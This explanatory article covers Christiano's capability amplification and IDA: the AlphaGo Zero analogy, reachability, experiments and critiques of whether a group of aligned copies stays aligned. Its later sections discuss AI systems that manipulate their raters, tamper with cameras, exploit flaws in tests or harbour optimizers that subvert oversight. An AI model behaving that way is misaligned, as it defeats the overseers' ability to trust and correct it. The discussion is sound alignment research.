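# Christiano's capability amplification problem: making a policy stronger while preserving its alignment

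## What the problem asks and what AlphaGo Zero has to do with it

Capability amplification is the problem of how to build a better but slower AI system by calling an existing one many times and taking much more time. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, posed the problem on 2 October 2016 in *Capability amplification*. He had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification". Over the next two years, amplification became half of a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). The other half, distillation, trains a fast model to reproduce what the slow system does, and the next round starts from that fast model.

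Christiano states the problem for *policies*, which are rules that map what a system observes to what it does. A trained model is a policy, and so is a person who answers questions for an hour.

Christiano came to the problem through the difficulty of specifying what counts as good behavior when training a powerful AI system. Training the system to copy people limits it to roughly human ability, and the reason for building such systems is to exceed that. Optimizing a simple written goal, such as making a bridge as unlikely as possible to fall down, leaves out almost everything else people care about, and Christiano thought that stating the real goals precisely would be a massive project in itself. Rewarding whatever looks good to a human judge also fails, because he wanted systems that improve on human judgment. And many of the consequences people care about take decades to arrive, too late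 to use in training. The most plausible alternative he saw was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior. He expected it to run into hard philosophical problems, and probably to need something like amplification anyway.

Christiano proposed leaving "good" undefined and instead defining a step that turns a policy into a better one. People who cannot describe an ideal system may still be able to see how to improve the one they have.

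### Salt and sugar

In Christiano's example, a person has twenty seconds and a question-answering system A to work out whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water (a realistic version might allow eight hours). A can't answer this when asked directly, so the person asks how to quantify solubility. A answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a liter, and A gives 360 grams for salt and two kilograms for sugar. The person therefore answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

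The person and A together form the amplified policy, which Christiano writes A⁺. A learned nothing in those twenty seconds. It supplied a definition and two facts, while the person chose the questions and did the division. This is an example of decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions, answering them separately and combining the answers. Most later versions of amplification depend on it. The example is easy because a person who does not know the answer can still see which facts would settle it.

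The problem is to use a policy A to implement a strictly better policy A⁺. Christiano defines one policy as at least as good as another if we are at least as happy with it in any situation we think might arise in practice. A⁺ may use much more computation than A. For example, if A runs in one second and A⁺ has a day, A⁺ can call A 86,400 times in sequence, and many more times if copies run in parallel. The person implementing A⁺ may also ignore A and work from scratch, so amplifying an empty policy that does nothing produces whatever a person can do alone in a day. Christiano calls a policy *reachable* if repeated amplification can produce it.

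This seems easier than building a good AI system outright because, as Christiano points out, the builder starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the target, and the result may be slow. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented when Christiano reposted the essay, thought that having the weaker policy helped little by itself, because anyone who could efficiently strengthen any weak policy could start from a neural network with random weights and repeat until they had solved the whole problem. Shah was more interested in the extra time and computing power the result is allowed to use.

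In 2016 Christiano was unsure that either advantage amounted to much, and thought the problem might just be the original alignment problem reworded. He called it less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. He thought it an unlikely direction for machine learning researchers, though perhaps a good one for philosophically inclined people.

### How AlphaGo Zero works

A year later, on 18 October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go from random play (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). The next day Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which presented the program as a proof of concept for his alignment strategy.

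*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the technical account. A single neural network takes in the board and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The network alone could play by picking the move with the highest probability, but AlphaGo Zero runs a search before choosing a move.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations in 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions found so far beyond that move. U is proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts earlier visits, so moves to which the network assigns a high probability get a large bonus at first, which shrinks as the search revisits them. When a simulation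 reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the search updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π. These usually pick much stronger moves than p does, so Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator".

Then comes training. The program plays whole games against itself, choosing each move by search, and the rules of Go determine the winner, z. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

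l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² measures the error in predicting the winner, −π · log p is large when the network gives low probability to moves the search favored, and c‖θ‖² keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. The next round of games uses the updated network, which makes the search stronger and so gives the network a better player to predict. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

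A later tournament with a larger network shows how much search adds. The network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. These are Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning. Even without search, the network nearly matched the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that used search to beat the European champion. Training had therefore given the network much of the benefit of looking ahead, even when it plays without search.

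Christiano's scheme has the same structure, with an *overseer* in place of the tree search. The overseer is the person, or the person with AI helpers, whose judgment trains the policy.

| AlphaGo Zero | Iterated distillation and amplification |
|---|---|
| The network's suggested moves and win estimate | The fast policy A |
| A tree search that consults the network at every new position | Amplification: the overseer consults A many times |
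| Training the network to predict the search's choice | Distillation: training a new A to reproduce the amplified system's output |
| The winner under the rules of Go | No counterpart |

Christiano's 2017 post is wrong to include rollouts in AlphaGo Zero's amplification step, which it describes as tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a fast, random game that a program plays out from a position to estimate who is ahead. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's own estimates, and Silver and Hassabis list the absence of rollouts among its differences from those versions. AlphaGo Zero does play its training games to a finish and uses the results to correct v, so the actual outcome under the rules is used in training, outside the amplification step. The mapping still holds after this correction, but the correction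 matters for the comparison below.

The post also changed the problem statement. In 2016, A⁺ had to be a policy that people were happier with, a standard that combines how capable a policy is with what it is trying to do. In 2017, Christiano asked for a way to improve a policy *while preserving its alignment*. He defined an "intent aligned" system in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) as one that is trying to do what we want it to do. An assistant that tries to book the right flight but gets the date wrong is aligned but not very capable. In the 2017 post, Christiano called designing such an amplification step "a tractable problem today" that researchers could study with existing machine learning or with groups of people.

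### The loop

In October 2018, Christiano began collecting these essays on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, as the sequence *Iterated Amplification*. It includes the outline, first published in March 2018, in which Ajeya Cotra gave the scheme its usual name. The AlphaGo Zero post, written in 2017, reappeared there on 9 January 2019 and the 2016 essay on 20 January, so people who followed the series read the more optimistic assessment first. Liam Donovan, commenting under the 2016 essay, was "very surprised" to read that the problem was less tractable than the others and asked for an explanation. The 2017 post does not mention the earlier assessment. Christiano was probably more optimistic in 2017 partly because there was a working program in which to try candidate methods, since he remarks in that post that researchers could already get empirical feedback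 on what works.

Cotra explains the loop with the example of a personal assistant. A human overseer, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do an assistant's work by imitation or some similarly narrow method. Cotra assumes that A[0] is nearly as capable as H, which was more than imitation learning could achieve in 2018. A[0] can do nothing H could not do, but it runs faster and H can use as many copies as needed. One copy finds a time for the client's team meeting, another works out what to order for lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. This larger system, Amplify(H, A[0]), makes better decisions than H alone but needs far more resources to run. Distillation then trains A[1] to reproduce the system's decisions quickly. H next works with copies of A[1], and the procedure keeps repeating the step A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

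*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns the loop into a training algorithm for question answering. H receives a question, asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then writes a final answer. The model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers. To save H's time, a second model learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies, and it soon produces most of the training data. At the start, the main model answers at random, so H effectively works alone. Once the model has learned to reproduce H's simplest answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions.

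In theory, the growth is exponential. If H always asks three subquestions and every copy is perfect, the tenth round gives the same answer as a hierarchy of 29,524 copies of H would. No one assembles that hierarchy, because each round adds a single layer and distillation compresses the rest. The trained model doesn't have to work by decomposition, and may learn shortcuts that treat a question as a whole.

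Cotra lists what has to hold for this to produce a system that is both aligned and very capable, and considers the list necessary but probably not sufficient:

- Distillation must preserve alignment. The fast model has to behave as the overseer would have behaved, without new aims of its own and without losing anything important that the overseer values.
- Amplification must preserve alignment. Many calls to an aligned A must combine into a system that does not push toward results nobody wanted.
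- Some human experts must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability through repeated amplification. Cotra supposes a threshold of general capability above which a person with unlimited time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve, and that some people are above it.

### Where the analogy stops

AlphaGo Zero met its own versions of these demands, but it could rely on the rules of Go to determine who won, whatever the players believed. IDA would have no such external objective, and Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and the AlphaGo Zero family of programs. In their scheme, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how a human chooses subquestions and combines the replies, which is why they say a human has to take part.

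Charlie Steiner pursued this point in the comments on the reposted AlphaGo Zero essay. Christiano agreed that there was "a real sense" in which AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Steiner then realized that he had misread part of the proposal and that the "tree" in amplification was a tree of subtasks. He thought this made the analogy closer, but he still worried about grounding. Another commenter suggested that amplification is grounded too, because at the bottom of the tree a human answers without access to A. Steiner accepted this for collecting training data, but a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides move at random, whereas a simulated chain of questions and answers provides no such signal.

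Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his objection on the same gap. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he attributes AlphaGo's alignment to its precise, formal measure of success and asks what would happen without one. He imagines a recurrent neural network, one that feeds its own state back into itself, which plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 iterations. The first network then starts from that state and runs for another 200 iterations, and the training is repeated. By hypothesis, the original network does not improve forever, and once it settles on a bad judgment, nothing in the setup can correct it. Repeating the process therefore need not keep producing better play, even if the original network was "trying to win".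 Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified would become very smart if it ran without limit.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans to converge eventually on good enough answers. This shifts the disagreement from Go to whether humans would converge in this way, and AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about that.

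Later work with language models fits Yudkowsky's picture fairly well. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that repeatedly trains on its own output with no new data can make measurable gains "up to a point". Self-improvement is most powerful where answers are easy to check, as in code and mathematics, where a program can run or verify them. These checks play the same role as the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero. However, these methods have no human overseer who breaks questions into subquestions, so their limits do not apply directly to IDA.

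Go also obscures the distinction Christiano cares about most, between capability and alignment, because people rate Go programs only by how often they win. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (Alex Mennen, 2018) separates the two with examples. A program that is plainly trying to win but loses to moderately skilled players is aligned and weak. A program that assigns arbitrary values to board positions and uses tree search to steer games toward the ones it rates highly is capable and misaligned. AlphaGo Zero moves toward misalignment whenever its network overrates a bad position, since the search then steers toward that position. Mennen argues that the program corrects such errors when its estimates for later positions expose them, so search raises both alignment and capability, while retraining lowers both a little by copying imperfectly. He thinks IDA should aim for the same balance,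 with each amplification able to repair any damage from the previous distillation. However, the repair in Go ultimately depends on who won the game, while in IDA it would depend on the overseer noticing the error.

Christiano says in the 2017 post that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment". A commenter, Ofer, explained why: the search maximizes whatever function it is given, and if that function captures people's wishes imperfectly, a strong enough search will find results they do not want. Christiano later called this kind of search or selection inside a system "problematic optimization". He keeps AlphaGo Zero's loop but replaces the search with another operation, such as letting a policy "think longer" by applying it many times to a shared workspace. He thought this might make a policy both smarter and more aligned, if it started out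 close enough to aligned to "want", in some sense, to be aligned.

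## How much stronger amplification can make a policy

Amplification is useful only if a person with many copies of a weak policy can do things that neither could do alone, and if the gains continue when the step repeats. Christiano's 2016 essay defines terms for asking where the gains stop.

### Reachable policies and obstructions

The definitions start from a class of policies, 𝒜, that people can implement efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. Christiano writes A ⪰ B when we are at least as happy with A as with B. During the day allowed for amplification, the amplified policy alternately receives observations and returns actions. After that, it returns an empty action to every later observation, so one policy can be better than another by lasting longer.

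A policy C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, so a single amplification of A is already at least as good as C.
- Some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the empty policy, ∅. An *obstruction* divides 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and a higher part 𝓗 so that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. Christiano wanted researchers to pair an amplification method that reaches many policies with an obstruction proving that it reaches no more.

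Christiano's example of an obstruction is a person whose brain stores a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value is to read the string to the person, one bit per second. If amplification lasts N seconds, nobody can ask about a string of N + 1 bits. Further rounds of amplification don't help, because a policy built from answers about short strings has no information about longer ones. How much this matters depends on what f contains. Losing random bits does no harm. If f contains the person's deeper values, he thought an AI system could manage for some time with a rough idea of them, as long as it avoided terrible outcomes, stayed under human control and kept up with its competitors. The worst case is that f contains knowledge about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without that knowledge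 may lose to one that has it.

The ordering ⪰ combines ability and alignment in one judgment, so an obstruction could concern either one. Nearly all the experiments so far measure only ability.

Rohin Shah, a commenter, pointed out that the ordering is only partial. If one policy drafts better contracts and another gives better medical advice, neither is at least as good as the other in every situation. This matters because Christiano also describes reachability as a chain in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. The medical policy is "no better than" the contract policy because the two can't be ranked, so a chain could jump to a policy that amplification never produced. Shah proposed requiring each amplification to be at least as good as the next policy in the chain. Another commenter, Hoagy, suggested comparing policies by how happy we are with them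 on average, but acknowledged that this is much weaker. An average would allow good results in common situations to outweigh a disaster in a rare one.

Chris Leong's objection is harder to answer. The definition lets a chain continue from a policy worse than A⁺, and the worse policy may amplify better. For example, a system that solves fewer problems alone might be a more useful helper if it answers subquestions clearly. So a policy can count as reachable even if nobody knows which weaker policies lead to it, and Leong doubted there was a tractable way to find them.

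### From a hint to a shared memory

Christiano describes four ways to build A⁺, in order of increasing power. In the simplest, one copy of A reads the observation and writes a hint, and another copy reads both and acts. Together they have twice as long to think as one copy would.

In the next scheme, a leader, also running A, can create helpers, copy them and ask them questions. A hint is the special case of one helper and one question. Christiano then lets the helpers create helpers of their own. Their messages can contain pointers to other agents, so an agent can pass on a body of information far too large to read.

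The most powerful version adds a large external memory. The observation goes into the memory, and the leader learns only where to find it. Any agent can run a program on the memory's contents, and the leader can choose a program whose output becomes the action. No agent therefore has to read a whole problem or write a whole answer. Christiano later described meta-execution, a formal version of this scheme, as his best proposal at the time.

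### Why repetition leads to HCH

Let H be what a person does in the available time with every tool except A. Then ∅⁺ is a simple computation that calls H. The next policy, ∅⁺⁺, calls H and ∅⁺, but since ∅⁺ calls only H, we can rewrite ∅⁺⁺ as a computation that calls only H. The same substitution works for every later round. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of rounds, although each policy's description stays short.

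This sequence of repeated amplifications converges to a fixed point, Ω, under "simple ergodicity assumptions" that Christiano does not spell out. He describes Ω as very similar to HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imaginary process in which a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it with the same machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end, so nobody could actually run HCH.

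If Ω cannot do something, no number of rounds will produce a policy that can. This limits an argument from 2018, when Christiano and colleagues pointed out that teamwork does not have to be efficient, because ten agents that together do "10% better" than one still provide a useful training signal. That improvement is enough for one round to succeed, but many rounds still cannot take the policy beyond what Ω can do.

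Christiano tested the idea on the task of writing a textbook about general relativity. To make the task hard, he assumed that each copy of H works for one day and has never encountered calculus. It may be impossible to teach such a person general relativity in a day, so the copies must write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understands, with the understanding spread across the group. Christiano considered this a hard problem and thought the most interesting obstruction to study was concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy.

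Two mathematical results show that each copy's limited working context isn't the only difficulty. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a language model with a working context of length S can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S, if it can call itself on a subtask, receive only the answer and discard the intermediate reasoning.

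A simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape shows why. To find the symbol at position j after step i, a copy asks which symbols were at j and the neighboring positions after step i − 1, then applies the computer's rule. Each copy needs the original input, the rule and the numbers i and j, and thirty bits are enough to number about a billion steps. Evan Hubinger had proved a similar result for HCH in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), where EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

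So a large enough group of people who know no calculus could, in principle, run a program that writes the textbook. But somebody would have to supply the program, and the people running it would not be judging what it wrote. Running it would also take an enormous amount of computation. Yang and colleagues note that the chain of calls may have to be exponentially deep, and that copies may answer the same subquestions repeatedly unless the system stores the answers. Each call must also read whatever part of the input its answer depends on. The proofs don't establish whether people can find decompositions that they understand and that are practical to run.

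### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a chain of definitions. One of the others, permutation powering, is easy to work by hand. A permutation σ sends each number in a set to another number in the set, and the question is where a number ends up after k applications, written σᵏ(x). The decomposition halves k:

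σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. To find σ⁵(1), the decomposer asks the model for σ²(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ²(2) and gets 3. Finally it looks up σ(3), which is 5. The decomposer can square or cube a permutation by looking up single steps, without help from the model. Once the model has learned those answers, the decomposer can use them to compute powers 4 to 7, then use those to compute powers 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

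The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the decomposer, depending on the task. The model still trained on many answers, but the amplified system generated them, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

This is good evidence that the loop can build an ability from simple pieces without anyone supplying the final answers. However, a hand-written algorithm replaced the human, and it always split the question correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

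### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied this from September to November 2018 by having programmers work in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the experiment in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code left by earlier players and add something useful. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a chain of 41 players made substantial progress but never found a bug in one line of the code. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the notes, and making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

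The low success rate is weaker evidence against decomposition than it looks. Between them, the players spent an average of 72 minutes per problem (48 hours in total), and a single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

Ought also asked participants to answer questions by splitting them into trees of subquestions. *What we do and why* (2019) reports that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 Ought switched to a problem it expected to be easier, judging answers that experts had already produced. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question led to a new contest with a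 new judge. These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months and took up 195 assignments without reaching an answer. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

The next experiment, Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used smaller trees and gave clearer numbers. Experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

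The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. With two-level arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its accuracy was 69 percent. But Ought chose the cutoffs afterwards to fit the data, and a different choice lowered accuracy to 55 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim. Ought also couldn't show that two levels worked better than one, which matters because amplification depends on deeper trees working better.

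Some of the errors resemble the textbook problem on a small scale. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so a reader of the whole review would have understood, but no short quotation could have made it clear to someone who saw only one step. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but had not shown this when it moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

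### Language models that call themselves

Language models have since made large trees of subquestions practical. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives only a short prefix and some facts such as the prompt's length. It writes code to inspect the text, split it and call a language model on the pieces. This is close to the last of Christiano's four schemes, which also uses external memory and programs, except that a model rather than a human chooses the questions.

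Zhang and colleagues varied how deeply the calls could nest. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of their tests. The pairs test requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, and the code test consists of questions about collections of software files. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls.

| Model and test | Model alone | Code and memory, no subcalls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
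|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5, code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5's results on the pairs test are the best evidence for amplification, because every extra level helped and the list was short enough for the model to read at once. Even there, the largest gain came from the code and memory, before the model made any calls. Qwen3-Coder did worse on the code test with each added level. Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble with depth to frequent programming errors, which spread through the subcalls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion could produce redundant calls, malformed output and very high costs.

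How much amplification helps depends on the questions. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 percent, and the recursive version solved 50.6 percent. But on the mathematics problems in the set, recursion reduced the score from 26 percent to 5.6 percent. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to decompose the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32 percent and the overall score to 65.6 percent. So the model could solve the pieces of many problems that it was bad at decomposing.

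Researchers now train models to divide tasks better. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to decide when to hand a subtask to a new instance of themselves and how to combine the results. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), leading coding and research agents already have one model call copies of itself. The paper also reports that a model trained on shallow trees can apply the skill to deeper ones, which is the kind of growth with depth that Ought had hoped to see.

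Some parts of a task may still be hard to divide. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, ranging from one small enough to run locally to a frontier model. They all scored the same on the decomposed subtasks, largely because ordinary code handled everything that followed fixed rules. Stronger models did better on the one task that did not decompose.

These results are strong evidence that amplification can add a lot of ability in one round, at least when a task is long and its pieces are simple. They are weaker evidence about Ω, because the models have already learned calculus and much else from their training data, so they start far from the empty policy. A modern version of the textbook test would need a concept that no single copy of the model can understand.

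### What a model knows and cannot explain

By 2020 Christiano had described a more specific obstruction, which he called inaccessible information. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. People can check its predictions, but the model may make them using a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, and nobody can check a report about that. Christiano counts information as inaccessible unless people can check it, using other accessible information where necessary, or a model trained on checkable questions would also answer correctly about it.

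Decomposition works when an answer depends on reasons that someone can ask about separately. A trained model's judgment that some code will be hard to maintain may depend on thousands of small regularities in its training data, with no justification except that similar judgments have usually been right. Splitting the question further would not reveal those regularities. Training the model to give plausible answers doesn't solve the problem either, since it may learn to give whatever answer the trainer finds most convincing.

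This is the worst case of the random function from 2016, with the knowledge now inside the trained model instead of a person's brain. Christiano feared that AI systems pursuing other goals could use such knowledge while systems built by amplification could not. He compared the amplified systems to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured quantities, and so uses up its customers' goodwill and lets its code decay. He did not find it very plausible that amplification alone could be a complete solution, but he told a commenter that he had not become more pessimistic about it. He considered it by far the best concrete strategy available and thought other approaches faced the same difficulty.

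Christiano then worked on the difficulty directly in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

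## Whether a group of aligned copies is itself aligned

Extra ability is only worth having if the amplified system still tries to do what its overseer wants. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, even if every copy inside it was well-meaning. His argument in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* has two premises. The first is that an agent's alignment acts on what the agent understands, so someone who doesn't know what a machine is for can't steer it toward good uses. The second is that a large group can understand something that none of its members does. If both are true, the members' good intentions may have no influence on what the group does with that understanding.

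Yudkowsky adapts the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces replies in good Chinese. Searle concluded that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese because the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room may well understand Chinese, and that concluding the whole is aligned because its parts are aligned is the same mistake in reverse. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order.

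Christiano had told Yudkowsky that a large amplified system, before distillation, might look like people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers. None of them would have any concept of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Christiano had also challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a system could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). Each copy runs for at most a day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. Acceleration is an everyday metaphor for second derivatives, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor for Hessian-free optimization that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, let alone invent it. He could see the copies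 succeeding only by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program without understanding it, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Allowing them to break the rules when their consciences objected wouldn't help, because they could not tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

Yudkowsky's argument is similar in structure to the textbook example in the previous section, but it concerns control as well as ability. It shows that having aligned members is not enough to guarantee an aligned group, though the group may still be aligned. He asked Christiano what further assumption would guarantee it.

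### Christiano's reply

Christiano agrees that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," as he wrote in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 essay by the alignment writer Wei Dai. He assumes that misalignment comes specifically from optimization pressures inside the system that push toward bad results. He wants to build weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat the process.

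One badly chosen subquestion can break this plan. Christiano's example is a helper who asks, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" This question selects for speed alone, regardless of what else the user cares about. He would have the helper ask for a fast method together with its pros and cons, worked out at the same time. Asking which behavior is best according to values V has the same fault, because it treats a guess about the user's values as final. He would ask what to do *given that* V is the best guess, which leaves a reason to find out more. If a helper reasons backward from V and arrives at a step such as stopping a meddlesome human from interfering, it should recognize that the step is bad. Christiano thought all the optimization in the system could probably work this way, but he wasn't sure.

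One commenter on Yudkowsky's post found this willfully blind. "Of course" there is pressure toward misalignment, the commenter wrote, since even ordinary people who act on someone else's behalf have interests of their own. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have done it. He also listed pressures that worried him:

- People in the system may optimize hard for something in order to stay competitive, and may be unable to align that optimization.
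- Ideas may spread through the group because they are good at spreading.
- A copy may sometimes start to pursue harmful ends, at random or in unusual situations.

Yudkowsky suggested that a group of aligned copies might end up running something like an evolutionary search for whatever its members rate most highly. If the search became much smarter than the members, he would expect it to manipulate them into giving high ratings. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would put them "back to square one".

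The two of them agree on the logic. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far intellectual work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

### Human transistors

Another commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* posed a dilemma. Suppose the task is to work out how to upload a human mind and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter thought this would take at least the equivalent of a year's reasoning by a competent scientist, with new ideas building on earlier ones. If the system divides that reasoning among people who each see very little of it, they become "human transistors" in a machine whose reasoning none of them can follow. They don't know how to make such a machine safe, so either they recognize the danger and don't do the work, or they run the machine anyway and may cause a catastrophe.

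Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week in turn, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they plausibly could, since a scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add to it. But the commenter thought ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not replace one scientist with a week unless they acted as transistors. The dilemma is therefore much weaker for long shifts than for short ones.

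For short shifts, Christiano suggested dividing the knowledge as well as the work. One person could handle constraint A and another constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies A and B" without holding either constraint in mind. He claimed that a group can divide anything it can formalize, including calculus, among its members, and that intuition mainly reaches the same conclusions faster. This answers doubts about the group's ability better than doubts about its alignment because, as Christiano acknowledged, people who manipulate a theory formally still need some way to tell whether it only makes predictions or is itself an optimizer.

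Christiano answered that checking a proposal may decompose into subquestions even when inventing it does not. If a discovery needs an insight that no set of subquestions would reproduce, the group can instead generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and test each one. This search is itself a powerful optimization, so it may turn up a candidate that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test. The group therefore needs a secure test, but it doesn't need to be able to think of the solution. Similarly, if the group adopts a hypothesis only because it predicts well, the hypothesis might contain an optimizer with its own aims. That optimizer would have to think about how to subvert the system, and Christiano hoped that members could find those thoughts by examining the hypothesis piece by piece. He expected each check to need only easier searches than the one it was checking, so the argument would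 not be circular.

This conjecture is the most important part of his reply. It could fail the way Ought's judges did when they missed a critic's scattered sarcasm, and a hostile optimizer would have a reason to scatter its reasoning on purpose.

Another comment under Yudkowsky's post raises a problem that seems harder to me. If many people carry out a tree search by passing messages, they need to do their jobs faithfully, but it doesn't matter whether they are kind. Safety then depends on whether tree search was the right procedure and whether it scores outcomes well. The commenter thought Christiano was "passing the alignment buck" to the design of the procedure, a problem that looked just as hard as the original one.

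Dai asked why one would not simply program the procedure into a computer. Christiano replied that the procedure might be far too slow to run directly, and that iterated amplification could train a fast approximation to it. He added that people who read only small inputs can still express much more than hand-written rules can, but he considered the speed advantage more important. He gave about a 50 percent probability that, if iterated amplification works at all, an algorithm could replace the human overseer. Safety would then depend entirely on the algorithm, not on the good character of the copies.

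In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up a task like designing Hessian-free optimization without acting as transistors. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years, but none had appeared when a reader asked about them two years later. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which he considered easier, and said that the work had gone much more slowly than he had hoped.

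### What small pieces leave out

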